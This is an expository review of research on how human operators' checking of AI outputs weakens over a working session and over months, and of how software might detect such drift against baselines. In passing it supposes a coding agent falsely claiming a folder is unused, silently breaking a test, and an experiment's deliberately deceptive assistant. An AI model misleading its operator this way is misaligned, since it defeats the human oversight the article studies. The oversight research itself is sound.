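# Detecting drift in how people check AI outputs during a working session

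## Human checking of AI outputs and why it can weaken

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. That person, the operator, may review the system's outputs, approve its actions or just use what it produces. An operator who checks carefully at the start of a working session may check very little by the end. Some researchers therefore propose that software record the operator's behaviour as well as the AI's, so that somebody notices when checking lapses.

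In a hypothetical example, a software developer works from nine until noon with a coding agent, an AI program that writes code, runs commands and edits files on her computer. The agent asks for her approval before each command or edit, and sends 120 requests in total, 20 in each half-hour. In the first half-hour, she opens the changed file or runs a test for 16 of the 20 requests, rejects three, and spends about 25 seconds on a typical decision. In the last half-hour, she checks three of the 20, rejects none, and usually answers within three seconds. During that time she approves request 112, a command that deletes a folder she still needs.

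The figures in the example are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that by default asks its users before it runs a command or modifies a file. In the example, the developer's verification rate (the share of outputs she checks by some recorded action) falls from 80 to 15 percent, while her acceptance rate (the share she approves) rises from 85 to 100 percent. We can't tell from these rates alone why she checks less. She may be tired, or so used to the approval prompt that she no longer reads it. The agent may also have done good work all morning, which would give her a sound reason to relax.

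### What oversight consists of

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They divide it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on a risk that monitoring reveals, for example by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else.

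Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some workable action to take. Most of these conditions are met at request 112. The prompt displays the folder's name, the developer knows her own project, and the reject button works. But she misses the cue because she doesn't read the name, though she probably would have read it at ten past nine.

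An operator's presence is poor evidence of checking, because an auditor would find the same safeguards throughout a session (a qualified person, a prompt, a way to refuse and a logged decision) however carefully the operator is checking. In their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the general point that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They add that the user of an agent pursues her own goal while also judging the agent's steps, its choice of tools and the possible consequences. Checking therefore takes a developer's time away from the feature she wants to finish.

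A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people have stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so a fully attentive operator would also approve nearly all of them. A study that the company ran through a research vendor provides stronger evidence. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it, although all of them were present and able to refuse, and the refusal rate was lower late in sessions than early. However, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published the result in support of an automatic replacement for these prompts.

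### Complacency, automation bias and overreliance

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Researchers disagree about when an observer may infer it. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that some infer complacency only after an error has slipped through, which they find somewhat circular because it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed outcome. The alternative is to compare how often operators check the system with how often they should. The first approach cannot provide an early warning because it identifies complacency only after an error has got through.

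Checking usually weakens because other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) recounts the classic demonstration, a flight simulation with people who were not pilots. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch the automation's failures. People who monitored the systems by hand detected over 70 percent of faults. Detection fell substantially when automation took over the monitoring and participants kept the other two tasks, but it did not fall when supervising the automation was their only job. Merritt and colleagues note that shifting attention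 towards the manual work may even be rational when the automation is highly reliable. Our developer also has plenty of manual work, because she writes her own code between prompts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion in place of one's own judgement, even when the suggestion is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish it from complacency, which is exposed by missing advice rather than incorrect advice. A developer who believes an agent's false claim that a folder is unused shows automation bias. If the agent breaks a test without mentioning it and she never looks at the test results, that is better described as complacency. Automation bias needs no time to develop, so she could show it at the start of a session.

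Overreliance is accepting wrong AI outputs that the operator should have rejected. It is an outcome that both complacency and automation bias can lead to. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Parasuraman and Riley, who call overreliance on automation "misuse", treat monitoring failures and decision biases as its results, and Gouraud and colleagues use overreliance and complacency as near-synonyms. The distinction is useful because overreliance in this sense requires an error. If the agent makes no mistakes one morning, the developer cannot over-rely on it that morning, however little she checks.

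### Vigilance decrement, habituation and fatigue

People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, traces the laboratory work to studies that Norman Mackworth published from 1948. His observers watched or listened for occasional targets and were clearly worse at detecting them after the first half-hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

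Researchers still dispute what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, the standard framework, separates two possibilities. The observer's sensitivity may drop, so that targets and non-targets become harder to tell apart, or her criterion may become stricter, so that she demands stronger evidence before she reports anything. Researchers measure sensitivity as *d′*, the distance between the average impressions made by targets and by non-targets, divided by the spread of those impressions. A stricter criterion lowers both correct detections and false reports, whereas a loss of sensitivity lowers correct detections but need not lower false reports. With a stricter criterion, the developer would still read each command but refuse only the most obviously bad ones.

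A simpler possibility is that the observer stops attending for stretches at a time. Gouraud and colleagues connect this with mind wandering, or thought unrelated to the task at hand. They describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. They leave open whether complacency frees the attention that then wanders or the wandering comes first. Stretches of inattention are hard to identify from performance data because the observer misses targets and makes no false reports, which looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

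Underload accounts attribute the decline in vigilance to monotony, while overload accounts attribute it to the hard work of monitoring, which uses up specific mental resources. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that the overload account does not assume a general loss of willpower. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) used workload and stress questionnaires to test the idea that observers simply withdraw their effort, and favored limited attention as the explanation.

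The vigilance decrement only partly fits the developer's morning. An observer in a traditional vigilance experiment waits for a rare target and otherwise does nothing, while the developer has to answer every prompt. Several of the early studies in the 2025 review also found that responses slowed as the watch went on. The developer's response time fell from 25 seconds to three. Part of that drop came from no longer opening files, but a vigilance decrement alone would not predict such quick approvals.

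Habituation is the weakening of a response to a prompt because the prompt has been repeated. It depends more on how many prompts there are and how similar they are than on how much time has passed. Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users click "approve" many times and stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which sounds more like habituation than tiredness. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. One would expect this difference if users had become habituated to permission requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

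Fatigue in the strict sense is a general decline in the capacity or readiness to work, which builds up with effort and lack of sleep and goes away with rest. It should affect everything the developer does, including the code she writes herself, whereas habituation may affect only how she responds to the prompt.

The table lists what an observer would expect to see in the running example if each term applied. These expectations come from the definitions and findings above, and several could hold on the same morning.

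| Term | Main cause | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Other work competes for attention, and the system seems reliable | She opens few files and test results, especially when her own coding is demanding |
| Automation bias | The system's suggestion replaces her own judgement | She reads the agent's explanation and agrees with it, even where the code contradicts it |
| Overreliance | Any lapse that lets a wrong output through | She approves an error, which is visible only to someone who knows the right answer |
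| Vigilance decrement | Long monitoring for rare signals | She misses more bad commands and reacts to them more slowly, then improves after a break |
| Habituation | Repetition of the same prompt | Her approvals get faster with each similar request, but she reads a prompt in an unfamiliar form |
| Fatigue | Accumulated effort or lack of sleep | Her own work becomes slower or more error-prone too |

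A falling verification rate is compatible with most of these rows, and also with trust calibration, in which an operator adjusts her reliance to match how reliable the system is.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make this problem worse. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where designers saw the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator was left with whatever they could not automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it failed. But skills deteriorate without use, and an operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a detailed picture of its current state. That operator is less prepared for an emergency than someone who had been running the plant by hand. Watching more closely is not a solution, because even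 a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Managers had tried to enforce attention by requiring operators to keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". In the same way, the developer at request 112 clicks "approve" without noticing what the request says.

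### The proposal to watch the operator

Bainbridge's remedy for rare plant failures was an automatic alarm, if necessary with "alarms on alarms". What Mitchell and colleagues call behavioural monitoring extends this idea to the human check itself, and treats the quality of oversight as something an organisation can measure. They suggest watching for review time that drops while the approval rate stays constant, review time that fails to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex, and a declining rate of disagreement with the agent. They also propose tracking whether the operator asks for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. An organisation can also plant known errors in the agent's output and give operators who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such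 monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

The framework of Gaube and colleagues allows for such a second watcher. They place a layer of systemic oversight above the person who oversees individual outputs in real time. This layer looks for patterns across many tasks and can change the task, the organisation or working conditions. In the developer's case, it could begin with software that compares her current behaviour with her earlier behaviour. A record of her first half-hour would serve as the baseline. The software would look for drift, a sustained departure from that baseline, and would respond, perhaps by suggesting a break or slowing the approval step for commands that delete files.

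The case for building this rests on five premises. If all of them hold, fewer of the AI's errors get past the operator.

1. **Behaviour changes.** Operators' checking shifts over a session or over months of use, by more than the ordinary variation from one request to the next.
2. **Records show the change.** What an interface can log, such as opened files and the time to each decision, moves when the operator's checking moves.
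3. **The change means worse checking.** The developer at noon misses errors that she would have caught at nine, and has not merely learned which requests are safe to wave through.
4. **A detector finds it without too many false alarms.** A statistical rule picks up the change early enough to matter, which here means before request 112, and seldom raises a signal on mornings when her behaviour has stayed the same.
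5. **The response helps.** Whatever follows the signal leads her to catch more errors than she would have caught without it.

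## What counts as a departure from the session-start pattern

Drift requires four things: a measured behaviour, a reference period that supplies the baseline, a later comparison period, and a lasting difference between the two periods that the work itself does not explain. Saying only that an operator "checks less than before" leaves open how much less, since when, and on what kind of work. In the running example, the behaviour is whether the developer checks a request before she answers it, the reference period is her first half-hour, and the comparison period is her last half-hour.

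The condition about the work takes some arithmetic. Sort the requests into kinds. Let *pₖ* be the share of kind *k* that she checked in the reference period, and *wₖ* the share of the comparison period's requests that belong to kind *k*. An operator whose habits had not changed would then check, on average,

expected rate = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + …

Drift is a gap between the actual checking rate and the expected rate that exceeds a preset margin and persists over several successive blocks of requests. It can also be an increase, since some operators start to check more.

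Suppose 16 of the developer's first 20 requests were consequential, such as edits to working code, and four were trivial, such as a corrected typo in a comment. She checked 15 of the consequential requests and one of the trivial ones. In the last half-hour, she makes four consequential requests and 16 trivial ones. If she still checked each kind at the same rate, she would check about 7.75 of these 20, or 39 percent, but she checks three, or 15 percent. The change in mix therefore accounts for about 41 points of the 65-point fall from her initial 80 percent, and 24 points remain as possible drift. Small changes in the baseline could alter this estimate a lot because it contains only four trivial requests. If she had checked all 16 consequential requests and no trivial ones at the start, the expected rate would be 20 percent and the gap only five points.

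### Behavioural drift as a research framework

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, use "drift" more broadly. They start from "entanglement", in which a person and an adaptive AI system shape each other over repeated use. The person's beliefs influence what she asks, she hands over some of the mental effort, and the system tailors its answers to her preferences. This produces drift, a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline towards a state that would be unlikely to arise otherwise.

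Drift can be cognitive or behavioural. Cognitive drift is a change in a person's beliefs, confidence, or what they accept as adequate evidence. Behavioural drift is a change in what they do, including which tasks they delegate to the AI and how thoroughly they verify its output. A falling verification rate would be behavioural drift, possibly caused by cognitive drift.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they offer their claims as conjectures for later studies to test. They collected no data. Part of their definition would also be hard to test with an interface log, because it depends on whether the developer would have reached the same state without the AI. Finding that out would take a comparison with similar people who work without one. The definition above leaves the cause open.

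The framework also looks for drift over a longer period, across sessions spanning days or weeks, and relies on a different observer, the user herself. She might notice during a weekly review that she keeps rephrasing the same question. This is difficult because, on the framework's own account, she is probably unaware of the change. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues try to address this by identifying outward cues of drift, and they recommend that researchers log verification behaviour in ways that preserve privacy. A session monitor would apply the same idea over a few hours.

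They are less consistent about harm. They write that drift "is not inherently harmful" and can accompany learning, but also that both kinds of drift imply a substantial loss of the user's agency. The first statement is easier to defend, because a person who learns which outputs need checking has arguably gained some control. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), another conceptual framework, treats overreliance as one visible sign of drift in the interaction between user and system, so it does not attribute overreliance to the user's misplaced trust alone.

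### Changes that resemble drift

If the developer checks requests 111 and 113 but approves 112 without checking it, she has had a single lapse. She may lose the folder as a result, but a detector designed to find lasting change should not flag the lapse. Requiring a second confirmation before every deletion would protect better against such mistakes. An operator who checks 15 percent of requests all morning isn't drifting either, even if 15 percent is too few.

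A change in the AI is harder to separate from a change in the person. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant that was helpful in one round and deceptive in the next. For short videos, the pattern of asking the assistant and then checking its answer against the video rose from 7.9 to 15.7 percent. Participants were responding to a different assistant, so their earlier behaviour was no longer a fair baseline. A monitor should therefore start a new baseline whenever the model changes. If the model stays the same and the operator changes how she checks because she has learned how reliable it is, that counts as drift, though it may be sensible.

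The operator's employer may not know that the model has changed, because a vendor can update what it serves under a fixed model name (Zhang and Esposito, 2026, *Reliability of AI Agents*). The falling rate of disagreement that Mitchell and colleagues read as growing acquiescence could therefore also come from an updated agent making fewer mistakes.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a parallel problem. When one AI model grades another's outputs, a falling score could mean that the product got worse or that the grader changed. Li has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since the items never change, only a change in the grader can widen the gap between its scores and the human labels. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with a silent grader update and never attributed it to the product. A human operator would soon recognise repeated items, so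 the closest equivalent would be fresh planted errors of matched difficulty.

### Four baselines

The session's first minutes are the most personal and immediate baseline because they reflect the operator's usual style, today's project and how she slept. The software needs no history of her. Mercedes-Benz's *International Coffee Day*, an anniversary notice for the company's drowsiness detector, describes how cars already use this method. The system builds a driver profile in the first few minutes of every trip and then compares it with current sensor data. It also accounts for the driving situation, including crosswinds and bumps in the road, which serves the same purpose as the expected rate above. In tests with almost 700 drivers, the company's scientists found that overtired people make small steering errors and correct them in a characteristic way.

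A checking monitor has no outside measure of good checking equivalent to the lane a car is steered in, because nothing in the developer's first half-hour shows how much checking would have been enough. Even in a car, the method depends on circumstances. A Mercedes-Benz owner's manual lists conditions that affect its system, including less than 30 minutes of driving, a poor road surface and a sporty driving style.

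Comparing an operator's sessions with their own earlier ones can reveal changes too slow to show in one morning. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. They split each person's reviews at the midpoint and found that the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier halves to 36.8 percent in the later ones.

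Yu and colleagues then tried to rule out changes in the work itself as the explanation. The typical size of the code changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months. In regressions for individual reviewers, accumulated experience predicted approval, while the calendar date hardly did. The regressions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and their effects can be separated only if the pace of reviewing varies. The study also had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the four agents it analysed individually all received updates during 2025, so a baseline from months ago may describe how someone treated a worse agent.

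Comparing an operator with others can reveal someone who is unusual from the start. It also helps distinguish a model update from fatigue, since an update should affect everyone who uses the model, while fatigue may affect only one person. But people differ a great deal even when nothing has changed. In Zhang and Esposito's study of reviewers who scored recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The reviewer who was harsher on that index flagged fewer critical failures, 2.0 percent against 5.0, so neither reviewer was stricter on both measures.

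When the harsher reviewer joined partway through, the raw scores stayed almost flat, and the improvement appeared only after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who was scoring. A monitor that compares an operator with a team average could be misleading in the same way when the team's membership changes. Comparison with peers also can't show who is right. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked as though the AI had improved.

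A required standard, such as "open the folder before approving its deletion", can show that an operator consistently checks too little, which a comparison with her own history cannot do. It does not show whether her behaviour has changed, and somebody has to decide what the standard should be. Operators can also meet a standard without checking anything that matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault. Those checks could all have counted towards a verification rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which sets a more demanding standard because the operator has to find the mistake to meet it.

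### Hard cases

The table sets out whether a monitor with each baseline would raise a signal in five awkward cases.

| Case | Session's first minutes | Own earlier sessions | Other operators | Required standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless from the first minute | No | Only if she used to check more | Yes, if the others check more | Yes |
| Over-checks while learning the tool | Yes, though the drop is harmless | Yes, while the learning period is the reference | No, once she matches the others | No, if she stays above it |
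| Declines slowly over weeks | No | Yes, if the reference period stays fixed | Yes, unless the others decline too | Only once she falls below it |
| Easy tasks first, hard ones later | Unreliable without hard tasks in the baseline | Reliable only if she has done similar tasks | Reliable only if they did similar tasks | Depends on whether it allows for difficulty |
| Moves from approving steps to reviewing the result | Yes, perhaps wrongly | Yes, perhaps wrongly | Yes, unless the others moved too | Depends on whether it prescribes the steps |

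An operator who is careless from the first minute and stays that way does not depart from the session-start pattern. A session-start monitor is correct to report no drift in this case, but this is a serious limitation. If two operators both end the morning checking 15 percent of outputs, the monitor flags only the one who began carefully. A minimum standard alongside the baseline would catch the other.

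Someone new to a tool may open every file to find out what the agent does. When she stops, the change in her behaviour is drift because it lasts, but nobody should want her to go back. The monitor could wait until her verification rate settles before recording a baseline, though by then it may record a bad habit as normal.

Checking can decline slowly across sessions without drifting within any of them. Suppose the developer's checking rate falls by one percentage point each working day but stays steady within each session. After 40 working days, it has dropped from 80 to 40 percent. Comparing each session with a rolling average of her last five barely helps, because each day's rate is only three points below that average. The monitor needs a fixed reference period, at least until the model or her job changes.

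When the easy tasks come first, the expected-rate formula can't be used because the reference period provides no *p* for hard tasks. An unchanged raw rate doesn't rule out a problem either, since a developer who checks 80 percent of typo corrections and later 80 percent of changes to a payment system may be taking too little care with the payment system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) report in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people without expertise rely more heavily on AI as tasks become more complex, and that research on reliance often leaves out task difficulty. A hard task may therefore lower someone's checking in the first hour as well as the third, and distinguishing this effect from drift requires a record of how that person handles hard tasks.

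The last case appears in usage data from Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows that interpretation, describing oversight as changing form instead of disappearing.

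The reading is plausible, but interruptions don't show how many errors people catch. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work so that the user can review related changes together. An operator who switches to reviewing this way needs a new measure, such as whether she runs the tests on the finished result, and a baseline for it. But a tired operator could also turn off the prompts and tell herself that she'll look at everything later. The monitor should at least record when the operator switched and whether she did the later review.

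### Trust calibration, and why drift is only a description

Trust calibration, or matching reliance to reliability, comes from research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to depend on a machine. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe the usual experiment, in which researchers vary how trustworthy the system is and measure whether people's reliance changes to match. An operator with calibrated trust who finds that her agent corrects typos flawlessly would check fewer of those corrections but keep checking deletions.

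Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, which are easy to confuse when interpreting a falling verification rate. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is observable behaviour, such as accepting its advice. Reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured how often people agreed with the AI, which cannot show whether the agreement was warranted. They add that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, which is what a drift monitor would record.

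Saying that checking has drifted therefore describes a change without judging whether oversight got worse. An observer can establish from the developer's log and a baseline that she checks fewer consequential requests than she did at nine. To call this worse oversight, the observer also needs to know how often the agent errs on such requests, how much harm an error would do and what else she did with the time, since less checking can be justified when the risk is low enough. Yu and colleagues' result also needs to be separated from their interpretation. Approval rose and reviewers wrote fewer comments, which they take as a sign of habituation, but reviewers would also write fewer comments if the code contained fewer faults.

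Sometimes nobody can make the judgement. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable reference point for judging the system, and a decision whose goals and options are already settled. A folder deletion comes close to meeting these conditions, because the developer either needs the folder or doesn't. An agent's proposed design for a large program is much further from meeting them, because there may be no single right answer and working with the agent may change what she wants from the program. Her log could show that she now spends two minutes reviewing such proposals instead of 20, but it could still be unclear whether the longer reviews led to better designs.

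## How checking changes within a session and over months

An operator's checking may change with time on task, experience or calendar time. Time on task resets each session, while experience accumulates across her sessions with the system. Calendar effects come from events such as new model versions, deadlines, different projects and news stories about AI. When the developer in the running example approves request 112 shortly before noon, she has been working for almost three hours. She may also have used the agent for three months, and her vendor may have updated the model last week. Any of these could explain why she checks less than she used to.

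The cause of a change in checking determines which baseline is useful. A record of the first half-hour of a session can reveal a decline in checking during that session, but not a slow decline across sessions. The effects of fatigue and practice can also cancel out. By noon the developer is more tired than she was at nine, but she has also had practice answering 111 requests.

### Missed failures in a flight simulator

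In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation like the one described earlier, in which automation monitors the aircraft's gauges. When people also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, they caught substantially fewer of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes, but not when monitoring the gauges was the only task.

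Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment of the same design in more detail. Twenty-four people each completed four half-hour sessions, with 16 gauge faults in every ten minutes. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed it. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 of every 16 faults for half the participants and nine of every 16 for the rest. In the variable condition, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

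People with variable automation and people with constant automation did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in all 11 later blocks. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80 percent of the failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low.

The gap widened more because people with variable automation improved than because the other group declined after 20 minutes. Both groups had caught faults at similarly high rates when they watched the gauges themselves, so much of the loss seems to have come when automation took over. A monitor that took the first ten minutes of automated work as its baseline could have recorded poor checking as normal. The instructions may also have contributed. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, although they also asked them to supervise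 the automation.

Within the constant condition, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two faults or seven in every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without changing the display. People in the constant condition then caught more faults, but still fewer than the others. On this account, an operator's habits depend heavily on her first impression of the system, and even a complete breakdown only partly corrects them.

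### Tired supervisors who still answer correctly

Later laboratory studies measured supervisors' attention over a session. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes on each of two days. They had to step in when it chose the wrong side. About every two minutes, they answered a question on a second screen about where their attention had just been. In the first ten minutes, 30 percent of the answers reported thoughts unrelated to the task. The share was only 33 percent by the middle of the session but reached 47 percent in the last ten minutes.

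In a study by Gouraud and colleagues, an autopilot made five errors in 67 manoeuvres on one day and 27 on the other. Participants trusted the error-prone autopilot less, but their minds wandered about as often. This did not support the researchers' expectation that a reliable autopilot would make people complacent and so increase mind wandering. An operator who distrusts her agent may still stop paying attention to it. While their minds wandered, participants had smaller pupils and rated the work as less demanding, which suggests they had partly disengaged from it.

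However, wandering thoughts don't necessarily lead to wrong answers. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) measured the brain activity of 18 people supervising a similar simulator. On each of two days, participants spent about an hour and a quarter judging whether the aircraft had taken the right way around an obstacle. It had taken the wrong way in 40 percent of cases. Participants' sleepiness rose from 3.7 at the start to 6.0 at the end on a nine-point scale, and they became more bored. When the aircraft made a mistake, theta activity, a slow brain rhythm that researchers associate with monitoring for errors, was weaker at the end of the sessions than at the start. Participants still judged 97.6 percent of cases correctly, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the start and the end.

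*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using eye movements. Twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change it made followed a rule. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, though this result was uncertain because people differed so much. Their accuracy stayed at about 90 percent. If anything, they answered slightly faster towards the end, which may reflect practice.

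The gap between the autopilot's changes had a clearer effect on response times than session length did. The gaps ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and people responded more slowly after longer ones. Before these slower responses, their eyes moved around the display less and rested longer in one place. The developer's 20 requests per half-hour arrive 90 seconds apart on average, but she fills the gaps with her own coding, so this result may not apply to her.

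A decline in performance would be hard to detect in either study. Somon and colleagues froze the simulation until the participant answered, with no time limit, and offered a break after every block of 25 cases. Participants made only about seven mistakes each in 300 cases, so few that an increase towards the end would be hard to see. Errors also appeared in four of every ten cases, whereas a vigilance decrement is produced by rare signals. Ficarella and colleagues gave participants a break halfway through. They also excluded unanswered trials, about one in ten, so their accuracy figure would not show whether people failed to respond to more changes as they tired.

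These tasks resemble the developer's in that a coding agent asking for permission also waits for an answer, so she doesn't need vigilance to notice the prompt. But she can answer without looking at the file, and she gets back to her own work sooner if she does. Participants who had no competing work lacked that reason to skip the check, so the results don't show that her checking would hold up until noon. They are still evidence against assuming that it must decline because she is yawning. A monitor that treated blinks or reported sleepiness as proof of poor checking would have raised alarms about people who were still answering correctly.

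### Reliance that builds up before the error

The simulator studies used conventional automation, and AI systems that answer questions or write code may affect people differently. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments with AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers, instead of helping people think a problem through, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system then gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors.

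This is close to the developer's situation, in which a morning of good work precedes the command that deletes her folder. But the article is a policy argument and gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or durations. It also describes an effect of accumulated help and does not establish whether the hours worked have a separate effect. The distinction matters in practice because a break may relieve tiredness but would not erase the experience of a morning of correct answers. An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same 120 requests, one group in a single morning and another in three short sessions on different days. If only the amount of experience matters, both groups should check equally little by request 112.

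The most direct evidence of change within a session of work with AI agents is still Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, who refused a dangerous command less often late in a session. Each tester saw only one such command, so the study compares different people. It can show that refusals are less common later on average, but not how one person's checking changes or how much it ordinarily varies from one request to the next. Detecting drift requires a change larger than that ordinary variation.

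### Seven months of code review

The evidence on changes over months comes from real work with AI. The GitHub study by Yu and colleagues, which compared earlier and later reviews, used public records of code changes that AI agents had submitted to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The 400 people in the main analysis had each reviewed at least ten such changes, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

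A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request further work or comment without a verdict. To track experience, Yu and colleagues sorted each person's reviews by date and divided them into tenths. The table compares the earliest tenth with the latest. Every review has one of the three outcomes, so the third row follows from the first two.

| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
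| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 points between these extremes, compared with 6.7 points between the earlier and later halves (30.1 to 36.8 percent). Both figures describe the same trend, since the first five tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five 36.7 percent, close to the figures for the halves. The paper also reports that requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent between the halves, but these are the values for the first and last tenths. The averages for the halves would be nearer 8.9 and 6.7 percent, a much smaller fall.

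Between the first and second halves of their reviews, approval rates rose for 52 percent of reviewers, fell for 28 percent and stayed the same for 20 percent. The typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so each half contained eight or nine, and one extra approval would move the rate by about 12 points. Someone who approved a third of all changes throughout would typically show a difference of about 23 points between the halves by chance alone. The reviewers' actual shifts averaged a rise of about six points, with a standard deviation of 25. The study therefore gives good evidence that the group changed but much weaker evidence about any particular person, and a drift monitor would have to judge individuals.

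Yu and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, and approved more of it for that reason (trust calibration).
- They may have had a growing backlog, which delayed their reviews and tended to end in approval.
- They may have become habituated, inspecting less after many positive experiences.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because of how reviewers' commenting changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. Across all reviewers, the change in approval and the change in commenting correlated at −0.56. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely.

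That argument is weaker than the correlation makes it look. Reviewers would also write fewer comments and approve more code if the code had fewer faults, even if they read every line. Well-calibrated trust would also justify inspecting less. The comments show how much reviewers wrote, which is only loosely related to how much they read.

Time to review is no easier to interpret. The median time between the submission of a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers could have been taking longer over each change, but Yu and colleagues think that changes waited longer in a queue and then received a shorter look, which would fit a growing workload. A shift in when the agents submitted their work could also have lengthened the wait. The records contain only the total time, and nobody measured how long reviewers had the code open.

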